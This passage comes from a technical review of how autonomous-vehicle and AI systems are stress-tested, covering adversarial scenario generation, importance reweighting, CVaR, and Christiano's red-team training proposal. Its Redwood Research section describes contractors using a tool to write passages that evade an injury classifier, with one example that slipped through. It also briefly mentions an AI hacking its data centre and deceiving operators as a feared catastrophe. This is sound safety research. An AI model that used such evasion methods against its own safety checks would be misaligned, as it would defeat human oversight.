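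The guaranteed upper bound can be loose. In a test based on a random walk, it was up to 2.5 times the true probability, which might be enough to reject an acceptable system. The problem can become severe when situations have many dimensions. The theorem that limits how many safe situations the method wrongly counts as failures includes an error term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of initial runs and d is the number of dimensions. For the car-following test, which has 15 dimensions, halving that term would take about 33,000 times as many initial runs.

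The guarantee also requires the monotonicity assumption. Arief and colleagues plotted sampled crashes for pairs of the first five dimensions in the car-following test and found them consistent with it. The assumption is reasonable for a simple rule that keeps its distance from the car ahead, but a neural network that interprets camera images might handle hard braking and fail on gentler braking because of a reflection. One safe run under hard braking would then lead the method to treat the gentler braking as safe, and the supposed upper bound could be too low.

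## Generating dangerous driving scenarios

In a driving simulator, testers control everything except the car under test, so they can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. A *scenario* specifies everything in one episode except the tested car's own decisions: the road, the starting positions, how the other road users move, and any errors in the car's sensors. After finding scenarios that end in a crash, testers still have to judge how much each crash matters.

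### Two crashes, three rankings

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a cut-in by the gap between the two cars and their relative speed. Suppose testers divide all cut-ins into cells, each covering a narrow range of gaps and speeds, and find two crashes. In crash A, the other car cuts in 12 metres ahead and the gap closes at 4 metres per second. A software fault makes the tested car brake late in this cell, though it copes with similar cut-ins. The cell accounts for 4 in every million cut-ins. In crash B, the other car cuts in 5 metres ahead and the gap closes at 8 metres per second. This cell accounts for only 1 in every million cut-ins, but the car brakes too weakly in all 20 cells of this kind, each equally rare.

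Falsification, the engineers' name for failure search, ranks the two crashes equally, since either one proves that the car can crash. A search for the most likely failure puts A first, because A is four times as likely as B. A method that preserves frequencies can sample dangerous cut-ins as often as needed, provided that it gives each one an importance weight. It puts crashes like B first, because the weighted results contain 20 of them for every 4 like A. Repairing the fault behind A would therefore lower the failure probability p by only a sixth.

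Even if the most likely failure is improbable, the overall probability of failure, p, can be large because many unlikely failures can add up.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars and treated the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner is an adversary that controls the car's surroundings.

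In their test, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour while one or two people cross. At every time step, the adversary chooses each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that person's position and velocity. Its reward is

- 0 when a collision occurs,
- −log(1 + M) for each time step before that, where M measures how far the chosen disturbance is from the expected one, relative to its usual spread, and
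- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian) if time runs out without a collision.

A run that ends with the pedestrian 2 metres away therefore receives a penalty of 12,000, while 50 steps of moderately odd behaviour, with M = 2, add a penalty of only about 55. For the adversary, any crash scores better than none, and crashes that need the least unusual behaviour score best. The distance term measures how close a run came to a crash, so the adversary can improve before it has caused one.

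Koren and colleagues tried a tree search and a neural network as adversaries. Both found collisions, but the neural network's were more likely to occur and took fewer simulator steps to find. The tested car followed a simple rule that ignored anyone not yet on the road, and the adversary exploited this. The researchers acknowledge that this rule isn't safe and say they only wanted to show that the search could expose bad driving.

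A failure is "most likely" only under the model of pedestrians, in which the average pedestrian holds course whether or not a car is coming. The researchers left a more realistic model to future work. The penalty is also a rough substitute for probability. Under a bell curve, the logarithm of the probability density falls by M²/2 from its peak. One lurch with M = 6, followed by five undisturbed steps, gives a total penalty of 1.9, while six steps with M = 2 give 6.6. The penalty therefore steers the adversary toward the lurch, although it is about 400 times less likely.

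### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that stress testing in simulation tends to produce crashes from which engineers learn nothing about how to improve the car, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. They also found that it tends to produce similar crashes repeatedly.

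Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them, to decide which collisions to count as failures. The rules define a minimum safe distance. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 25 miles per hour, with no reaction delay and their assumed braking strength of 0.7g, that distance is v²/(2 × 0.7g), or about 9 metres. Once two road users are too close both along and across the road, each must respond properly, for example by braking at a specified strength. The modified search counts a collision as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the episode.

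The researchers sampled 1,000 episodes from an adversary trained with this rule and 1,000 from one trained without it. Without the rule, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. With the rule, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the episode. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. The settings affect which failures the search finds, so they need to be chosen carefully.

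To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues gave the adversary an extra reward for crashes in which road users took different paths than in earlier crashes. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) instead estimates the whole distribution of failures, from which testers can draw many examples. To keep the calculation manageable, it splits a busy scene into pairs, each with the tested car and one other vehicle, and recombines the solutions.

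However, a car can sometimes avoid a crash that wouldn't be its fault. Liu and colleagues tested a car that crashed several times in a roundabout when it had the right of way and didn't respond to an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path. A rule based on fault might dismiss those crashes, but a more cautious driver could have prevented some of them.

One way to show that a crash was avoidable is to find another driver who avoids it. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a differential version of the method, which looks for scenarios where one system fails and another doesn't. They proposed it for comparing a system with a baseline, such as an earlier version, but it also provides evidence that a crash was avoidable. If both systems fail, it can't show whether the crash was avoidable, since both may drive badly.

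### Keeping the other drivers realistic

An adversary with full control of the traffic can make other cars swerve into the car being tested in ways that human drivers rarely do. In their survey, Corso and colleagues describe search objectives that favour more probable disturbances, and others that penalise road users for breaking traffic laws. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) starts with a network trained to imitate recorded drivers, then uses reinforcement learning to make the traffic more dangerous. It reports a 44% gain in efficiency over its baseline.

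Even if each driver behaves plausibly, the scenario as a whole may be extremely unlikely. In one simulated crash, three cars surrounded the tested car as one cut in ahead of it, another changed lanes behind it and the third accelerated. If each manoeuvre had a 1 in 1,000 chance at that moment and the drivers acted independently, the chance of all three would be 1 in a billion. To recognise how unlikely such a scenario is, testers have to track the probability of the whole sequence.

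### Dense reinforcement learning

That crash comes from Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, who developed a way to train dangerous traffic while preserving crash frequencies. The resulting test environment is naturalistic because the background cars usually drive as recorded drivers do, and adversarial because one of them sometimes makes a dangerous manoeuvre more often than a person would. It works as follows:

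1. **Model ordinary traffic.** Every tenth of a second, each background car chooses a lane change or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking, with probabilities taken from recorded driving.
2. **Identify critical moments.** A *criticality measure* gives a generous estimate of the chance of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. It also picks out the most dangerous background car and manoeuvre.
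3. **Remove the uneventful states.** The training program deletes every other moment from the record and joins the critical ones together, so the result of an episode passes directly from one critical moment to the one before it.
4. **Learn when to act.** At each critical moment, a neural network chooses the probability, between 0.1% and 99.9%, that the selected car makes the dangerous manoeuvre. Otherwise that car behaves naturally, as all the others do throughout.
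5. **Keep the weights.** The testers multiply each crash by its importance weight when they estimate the crash rate.

Deleting the uneventful states doesn't bias training if the background cars' actions in those states don't affect the chance of a crash. The gradients from those states then average to zero, which is the condition in Liu and Feng's theorem on the curse of rarity. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained eight background cars to cause as many crashes as possible. The method deleted 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. The cars learned to cause more crashes, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning they made no progress.

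The testers can calculate the weights one moment at a time. Suppose human drivers would make a dangerous cut-in 1 time in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. If the background car cuts in, the testers multiply the episode's weight by 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If it doesn't, they multiply by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. An episode in which the car doesn't cut in at the first two such moments, then cuts in at the third and causes a crash, counts as about 0.0012 of a crash. At every other moment the multiplier is 1, so the weights are less likely to degenerate on long trips than if every car behaved unnaturally at every step.

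The network's reward comes from the variance of the crash estimate. As before, f is the nominal density, g is the proposal density, and c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If h is the density of the distribution that generates the training episodes, the reward is

r(x) = −c(x) × (f(x)/g(x)) × (f(x)/h(x)).

Averaging over episodes drawn from h cancels one h and leaves

E[r(X)] = −∫ c(x) f(x)²/g(x) dx.

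The integral is an episode's average squared contribution to the crash estimate, so the proposal with the highest reward has the lowest variance.

The network should not generate its own training episodes (h = g), because every crash carries a negative reward. If the network stopped producing one kind of crash, the data would no longer include the penalty for neglecting that kind. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on its own episodes, the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate. They therefore used a fixed distribution for training, in which the selected car made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

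### How much testing it saves

The researchers compared how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
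| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the tested car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million ordinary tests and 3.21 of every 1,000 adversarial ones. Crashes became about 20,000 times more frequent, but testing was only 2,100 times faster because the crashes' weights vary. About 290 weighted crashes provided as much information as 30 ordinary ones. The comparison leaves out the training of the background cars, which ran on 500 processor cores.

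On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove alone while its software received simulated traffic. The speed-ups there aren't comparable with the others, because Feng and colleagues used a simpler traffic model to avoid the roughly 10,000 laps they would have needed with the model from the simulations.

The estimate's reliability depends on the criticality measure. If the measure fails to flag a dangerous situation, the background cars behave naturally in it, and the resulting crashes stay as rare as in ordinary traffic. The estimate will then usually be too low, as with any proposal that misses a failure mode.

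Feng and colleagues could check this because they also ran 234 million ordinary tests, which would include about 37 crashes at the measured rate. The two estimates of the total crash rate agreed, as did the crash types, impact speeds and near-miss patterns after weighting. With only about 37 crashes, the comparison could reveal an error of 50% but not one of 10%. Testers who use the method to avoid running millions of ordinary tests won't have this check.

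The estimate is also unbiased only for the simulated traffic. The study varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, but not conditions such as the weather. To limit computing time, it allowed only one background car at a time to act dangerously, so coordinated manoeuvres like the encirclement happened only at their natural rate.

### A two-part safety assessment

In 2025, Liu and colleagues built a safety assessment partly on this approach and applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Its "driver licensing test" checks basic competence in set scenarios, and its "driving intelligence test" estimates the crash rate in continuous traffic.

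The licensing test has 14 scenarios, chosen to represent 71.5% of crashes in comparable urban driving. For cut-ins, the researchers first measured how gaps and speeds vary in 11,701 recorded examples. They then calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake in each case. A case is high-risk if fewer than 1% of recorded human drivers braked that hard, and infeasible if none did. The test leaves out infeasible cases and trivial ones that need almost no response. This way of deciding which crashes are avoidable requires no judgement about blame, but it excludes crashes that a machine could prevent by braking harder than any recorded driver.

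Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. To pass a scenario, it had to avoid a collision in all three runs of every case. It failed 14 of 46 cases in the cut-in scenario, but the researchers deliberately chose more cases from the high-risk region, so this doesn't mean that it would crash in 30% of real cut-ins. The car stopped for pedestrians at a marked crossing in all 50 cases but hit those crossing elsewhere in 26 of 33. Some failures were in low-risk cases. In one, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and the car braked too late and too gently.

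For the driving intelligence test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The continuous traffic also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. In one case, a car edging into a small roundabout made Autoware replan its path and then stop permanently. Autoware's developers later fixed this fault.

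The system crashed about once every 330 miles, which is too often to show whether the method can measure rare crashes. Ordinary simulated traffic would have produced about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles. The estimate also covers only part of the system, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the true positions of other road users. They excluded laps on which the car got stuck.

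To check realism, Liu and colleagues compared simulated human drivers with Michigan crash records and found 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulation and 3.00 in the records. They had also used these records to set how often simulated drivers fail to pay attention, which weakens the match as evidence of realism. They say that simulating human behaviour realistically over long periods is still an unsolved problem.

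They also tried the licensing test on a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software, using a dummy car and a dummy child on remote-controlled platforms. The car passed all ten cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Scenarios from language models

A search over gaps and speeds can find only the kinds of crash that its designers thought to describe. Language models can suggest others. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several scenario generators. ChatScene turns a written description into a simulator program by assembling stored pieces of code. LLM-Attacker uses several language-model agents to choose which cars should threaten the car being tested, and LD-Scene uses a language model to guide a diffusion model that generates the traffic. SceneDiffuser++ simulates realistic traffic across a whole city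 but doesn't target a particular car's weaknesses.

Do and colleagues argue that a generator should base new scenarios on why a particular policy fails. Collisions can have different causes, such as detecting the danger too late or steering erratically. Their system, SPHINX, records which parts of the camera image influenced the policy, how uncertain its decisions were, and how abruptly its steering and braking changed. A model that interprets images and text uses this record to diagnose the failure. A language model then writes new scenarios that expose the same weakness, and the policy trains on them.

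SPHINX rejects scenarios that break the laws of physics or in which other vehicles break traffic rules. The traffic-rule filter is meant to remove unavoidable collisions, and Do and colleagues give the example of a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic. But a collision can be avoidable even when another vehicle breaks a rule. One of their five types of test scenario has a wrong-way driver, and policies retrained with SPHINX completed 81% to 93% of those scenarios without an infraction.

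The researchers retrained four driving policies with each of three generators. Averaged over the five scenario types, the original policies succeeded in 22% to 37% of tests. The retrained policies succeeded in 42% to 54% with ChatScene, 58% to 70% with LLM-Attacker, and 86% to 93% with SPHINX. The tests combined critical scenarios from all three generators, so each retrained policy faced some scenarios from the generator used to retrain it. This may have favoured whichever generator contributed the most tests.

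Converting these percentages into crash rates requires knowing how often such scenarios occur, which a danger score can't provide. For example, Yongzhi Liu (2026) proposes a score in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* that ranks scenarios by factors such as time to collision and lane departure but has no term for frequency. One of the policies in the SPHINX experiment, TransFuser, improved from 31% to 88%. If one trip in 10,000 includes such a scenario and the policy's other behaviour stays the same, its probability of failing on a trip falls by about 6 in 100,000, but if only one trip in 10 million does, it falls by about 6 in 100 million.

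## Training on failures that were searched for or oversampled

Once engineers can produce dangerous situations on demand, they can train a policy on them, but they have to decide whether to correct for how common danger has become in the training data. *Reweighted learning* multiplies each training update by an importance weight, so the policy still learns to do well under the nominal distribution. Adversarial training normally leaves the weights out, so the policy learns to do well under the training distribution, where danger is common.

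### Keeping the objective or changing it

Let R(θ, x) be the average reward in situation x for a policy whose adjustable numbers are θ. Ordinary training tries to maximise

J(θ) = ∫ f(x) R(θ, x) dx,

where f is the nominal density. Suppose the training situations come from a proposal density g instead. With importance weights, the average update is

∫ g(x) (f(x)/g(x)) ∇R(θ, x) dx = ∇J(θ),

where ∇ gives the direction in which the reward rises fastest. This is the same direction as in ordinary training. Without the weights, the average update is ∫ g(x) ∇R(θ, x) dx, which improves the average reward under g instead of f.

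The two objectives can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose a car's camera detects a dark patch on the motorway ahead. The patch is nearly always a shadow, but 1 time in 100,000 it is a load that has fallen off a lorry, and the two look the same on camera. If the car drives on, it crashes whenever the patch is a load. Braking hard avoids the load, but 1 time in 10,000 the vehicle behind runs into the car, so driving on is ten times safer.

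Suppose the engineers set their simulator so that half of the patches are fallen loads. Driving on then leads to a crash half the time, while braking still leads to one only 1 time in 10,000. An uncorrected learner will brake at every patch, and on real roads it will crash ten times as often as a car that drives on. A reweighted learner counts each load as 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002 of a case. It estimates the risk of driving on as 0.5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 100,000, which is lower than the risk of braking, so it correctly drives on.

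The uncorrected learner becomes too cautious because it can't distinguish the danger from something harmless. With a better camera, the best policy would be to brake for loads and ignore shadows, however often each appeared in training. Oversampling would then do no harm if the network could learn both responses.

Engineers may want to change the objective for a catastrophe, because reweighting makes the updates less noisy but doesn't make crashes matter more. If a crash in the running example reduced the reward by 1 point instead of 100,000, crashes would lower the average reward by only 0.00001 per trip, and even a perfectly accurate update would barely respond to them. Christiano's benchmark is the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, however unlikely the situation. Training on catastrophes without correcting for their rarity comes closer to that aim. It is also sometimes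 the only option, because calculating the weights requires known densities, and a dangerous example that a person writes by hand doesn't have a known density.

### Reweighted reinforcement learning

Reweighting can greatly reduce noise. In the running example, centring the proposal at the crash threshold reduces the error in a 1,000-trip batch's estimate of the average crash penalty from 1,000% to about 7%.

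Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied this idea to estimating how well a fixed policy performs. Their method keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward from each state s. After each step, which earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)],

where α sets the size of the update and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a rare event has a true probability of ε per step and the simulator raises this to ε̂. The weight w is then ε/ε̂ when the event happens and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) when it doesn't. The program adjusts ε̂ as it learns, according to how much of a state's value comes from rare events. If they account for half of it, the program makes them happen on half the steps.

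Frank and colleagues tested the method on a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed once every 1,460 days on average, and any failure cut off part of the network and incurred a large penalty. The program learned to simulate failures about once every 54 days per link. Its estimate of the policy's value settled quickly, while the estimate from ordinary learning varied widely and converged slowly to the same value. In another test, on small random systems, ordinary learning did worse even with 2,300 times as many simulated steps.

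The method requires engineers to know which event matters and what its true probability is, and to have a simulator in which they can change that probability. The event also has to be independent of the policy's actions, as a cable failure is. A car crash depends on how the policy drives, so engineers would have to oversample something that precedes a crash, such as ice on the road.

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, developed a method that improves the policy and also learns which rare events matter. Their example is a helicopter that unusual winds can crash. The method alternates between two updates:

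1. **Improve the policy.** It simulates a flight in wind drawn from the current proposal distribution, and multiplies the policy gradient by the flight's importance weight.
2. **Improve the proposal.** It adjusts the distribution of winds to reduce the variance of that gradient. Winds that cause crashes have a large effect on the gradient, so they become more common.

Rewards from crashes can be far larger than rewards from ordinary flights, so the method also sets a separate step size for each policy parameter. Ciosek and Whiteson found that the method learned faster and reached better policies than an ordinary policy gradient method in tests on a car climbing a hill and a simulated robot arm.

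They also prove that, under certain conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. One condition is that the proposal density is never zero, so in theory a poor proposal only slows learning. In practice, a proposal that misses a failure mode could slow learning so much that the policy never learns to avoid that failure. The second update also learns from simulated flights, so it has little to guide it towards a dangerous wind until one has occurred. On long flights, the importance weights can also degenerate, as they do when testers estimate p.

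### Christiano's red-team loop

In Christiano's 2016 proposal, the learner plays a game against the red team, or adversary, before each real episode:

1. The adversary controls the environment and the learner acts in it, producing a transcript.
2. If the oracle judges the transcript catastrophic, the learner trains on it with a reward of −1 and the adversary with a reward of +1. The count of safe games goes back to zero.
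3. If the transcript is safe, the adversary trains on it with a reward of −1.
4. After a chosen number of safe games in a row, the learner goes on to the real episode.

This approach works only if the adversary can find the failures, the oracle can recognise them, and fixing them also fixes the failures the adversary missed. Christiano himself wrote that the approach has serious problems and probably can't work alone.

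The first premise is doubtful because each new failure may be much harder to find than the last. Christiano later imagined a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 25th would take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it would eventually produce failures that the adversary had missed. A long run of safe games doesn't rule this out, because it only shows that this adversary rarely wins.

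Making a system more capable doesn't necessarily remove the failures either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were superhuman but highly vulnerable to adversaries. It warns that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance.

The second premise holds easily in a driving simulator, which can detect every collision, but not for systems whose actions people find hard to judge. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler follows Christiano in separating the problem of overseeing a system from that of preventing catastrophes. His experiment addressed only prevention, using a task in which ordinary people could recognise the failures.

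Whether the third premise holds depends on what the failures have in common. If a car brakes too late because it misjudges distance, training on a few crashes may prevent many others. If its crashes have several different causes, fixing one may not prevent crashes from the rest.

### Keeping injuries out of stories

Christiano suggested the experiment, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research carried it out. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues published the results in 2022 in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a possible next one. A second model, the *classifier*, scored each generated sentence by how likely it was to introduce an injury to a character, and the system rejected those with high scores. The researchers counted any injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

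Ziegler and colleagues set a very strict limit, rejecting any sentence with a score above about 0.002. This rejected about a quarter of harmless passages and 50% to 60% of the sentences that the language model proposed. Quality hardly suffered: raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The system could tolerate so many rejections because it could propose another sentence, but a car that brakes for a quarter of harmless shadows can't undo the braking. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the strict limit and say that other tasks may not allow one.

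The adversarial training had three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far.

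The training made attacks slower. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The passages that fooled the final classifier also seemed somewhat less severe, although only one researcher rated them, and only ten for each classifier. Most of them also fooled the earlier classifiers, which suggests they exploited old weaknesses rather than new ones caused by the training.

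The researchers found no improvement on ordinary text. They collected about 100,000 passages without any adversary, of which 2,447 contained injuries. At the strict limit, the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With so few misses, the test couldn't show whether training had halved the failure rate, doubled it or left it unchanged. Nor does a doubling of the time attackers need to find a failure mean that the classifier would fail half as often in use, because attackers don't choose passages at the frequencies with which they would occur there.

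Redwood's researchers later wrote that their first announcement of the project had been too positive. They had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced text describing an injury, but they still saw failures in random samples. After publishing the paper, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough for it to be accepted.

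The researchers offered several explanations. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier had little practice with severe ones. The researchers had updated the classifier only once during the final attack, so the contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. Even with a limit of 0.5, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of passages written with the tool, most of which contained injuries.

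The researchers also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. If so, the third premise failed, because the classifier learned to spot these attackers' examples without getting better at recognising injuries in general. More rounds of training might have forced contractors to write attacks that looked like ordinary text.

The researchers thought that better choices might have produced better results, so they didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work. They also came to think that the task was a poor model of the catastrophes that worried them most. Their classifier could fail by not understanding a sentence, whereas a system needs considerable skill to, for example, hack into its own data centre and deceive its operators. They hoped that a system capable of such behaviour could also learn to avoid it.

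### Training cars against an attacker that adapts

Driving policies are easier to train this way because a simulator can evaluate every episode automatically. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (March 2026) presents ADV-0, a method in which an attacker changes as the driving policy improves.

For each recorded traffic scene, a model of normal driving proposes several paths for another vehicle. The attacker estimates how much reward the car in training would earn against each path, and usually picks one that would leave it with little. The ideal attacker would choose paths with probability proportional to

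(probability in normal traffic) × exp(−reward/τ).

The temperature τ controls how aggressive the attacker is. At a very high temperature, the attacker drives like normal traffic, and near zero it always picks the worst path. The model of normal driving also learns from pairs of paths to favour the more harmful one in each pair, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The car then trains on the resulting scenes without importance weights.

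The researchers used traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and trained cars with six reinforcement learning algorithms, five times each. They then tested the cars in recorded traffic and against four attackers: ADV-0, two other scenario generators called CAT and SAGE, and a hand-designed attacker. The average percentages of episodes with a crash were:

| Trained against | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Hand-designed attacker |
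|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Hand-designed attacker | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

The gains carried over to attackers the cars hadn't trained against. Cars trained with ADV-0 crashed less often against CAT than cars trained against CAT did. They also completed 74% of their routes in recorded traffic, compared with 69% for cars trained without an attacker, so they hadn't become too cautious to make progress. On recorded scenes chosen because they were dangerous or unusual, with other traffic reacting to the car, near misses fell from 90% to 63%.

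But training with ADV-0 reduced crashes by about a quarter in recorded traffic and by 22% to 30% against the attackers. The similar reductions suggest that the cars may have improved at driving in general instead of learning to handle rare dangers. A car that crashes in 16% of ordinary scenes also has many common mistakes left to correct. The results therefore don't show how much adversarial training would help a car that crashes once in 100,000 trips.

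The attacker worked best at a moderate temperature. When it always chose the worst path, the cars learned less well, and the researchers suggest that it overwhelmed them early in training. When the temperature was too high, the attacker rarely exposed a weakness. ADV-0 also improved two systems that plan a path instead of controlling the car directly, reducing their crash rates from 36% to 26% and from 40% to 31%, though the researchers report some loss of efficiency.

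They also derive a lower bound on the car's average reward in the real world. The bound is the average reward against the attacker minus a term that grows with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's behaviour and normal traffic. Making an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 occur in half of all training scenes requires a divergence of at least 5. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the subtracted term would be about 300 times the highest possible total reward, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Even a tight bound would only cover average reward, which can be high while p is still unacceptable.

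### Limiting how abnormal the traffic becomes

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar penalty on abnormal traffic. A diffusion model trained on normal traffic generates each scene, while a control signal pushes a few selected vehicles towards a collision. The size of the push determines the Kullback–Leibler divergence from normal traffic, and the program penalises this divergence. An intensity setting starts low, so that the first scenes stay close to normal traffic, and rises as the driving policy improves.

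The researchers retrained a simple rule-based driving policy on the resulting scenes. In the scenes used for tuning, its failure rate fell by 100% at intensity 1 and by 43% at intensity 2. In separate test scenes, it fell by 30% to 37.5%. The improvement therefore carried over to new scenes, but much less than the tuning results suggested. In an earlier experiment, the original policy crashed in 51% of scenarios at intensity 2. If the same rate applied here, roughly a third of the test scenarios would still end in a crash after retraining.

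The retrained policy also showed some sign of extra caution. In the test scenes, its mean acceleration fell by 98% and 131% at the two intensities, which Guo and colleagues interpret as more conservative driving. In the tuning scenes at intensity 1, it rose by 27%, which they attribute to sharper manoeuvres to avoid familiar dangers. The measure is hard to interpret, since a fall of more than 100% means that the average changed sign. Guo and colleagues tested the retrained policy only against their own generator, with the attack switched on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would hold against a different attacker or whether the policy had become too cautious for ordinary traffic.

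## CVaR and other tail-risk objectives

Adversarial training changes which episodes a policy learns from, whereas a *tail-risk objective* keeps the same episodes but scores the policy only on the worst ones. This can work well when losses vary in size. But if the only loss is a catastrophe rarer than the chosen tail, the objective equals the ordinary average loss multiplied by a constant.

### Value at risk and CVaR

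Let L be the loss in one episode, and let α be the tail fraction, the share of all episodes that we count as the worst. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest loss that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of episodes.

Suppose ten equally likely episodes have losses of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 30, with a mean of 6.2. For a tail fraction of 20%, VaR is 6, because only two of the ten losses exceed it, and CVaR is (10 + 30)/2 = 20. If the worst loss grew from 30 to 3,000, CVaR would rise to 1,505, but VaR would still be 6, because it marks where the tail begins and doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it.

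A tail fraction of 25% covers two and a half episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to cases like this, where the edge of the tail can fall in the middle of a single value. Half of the episode with a loss of 6 counts, so CVaR is (30 + 10 + 3)/2.5 = 17.2. Their formula gives the same answer:

CVaR = min over v of { v + E[(L − v)⁺]/α },

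where (L − v)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds v, or zero if it doesn't. The minimum occurs when v equals VaR. At v = 6, two losses exceed v, by 4 and 24, so the average excess over all ten episodes is 2.8 and the formula gives 6 + 2.8/0.25 = 17.2. Other values of v give more, such as 17.6 at v = 4 and 18 at v = 10. Once v is fixed, the only remaining calculation is an ordinary average, and many learning methods depend on this.

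### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to train a policy on CVaR. Training runs a batch of N episodes, sorts them by loss, and takes the loss of the mildest episode in the worst fraction α as its estimate of VaR, v. It then computes

estimated gradient = (1/(αN)) × Σ (Lᵢ − v)⁺ × (direction for episode i),

and moves the policy a small step the opposite way, to reduce the loss. The directions are the same as in an ordinary policy gradient.

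Subtracting v is essential because changing the policy also moves episodes into and out of the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary gradient to the worst episodes without subtracting v can give an arbitrarily large error, however many episodes the batch contains.

They tested the method on Tetris, with a scoring rule that rewarded clearing several lines at once. Compared with ordinary training, training on the worst 5% of games lowered the average score but improved results in the worst games. The resulting policy avoided building deep, narrow gaps, which can score many points when a piece fills them but let the stack grow dangerously high in the meantime.

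The method uses very little of its data. With a tail fraction α of 1% and a batch of N = 1,000 episodes, 990 episodes affect the update only by showing that they aren't in the tail. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size at αN, here 10. The true gradient stays about the same size as α shrinks, so a smaller α leaves fewer episodes to estimate it.

The discarded episodes are the successful ones. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe how this "blindness to success" slows learning. If a car handles an icy bend well, that trip falls outside the tail, so the update is not based on anything the car did right there.

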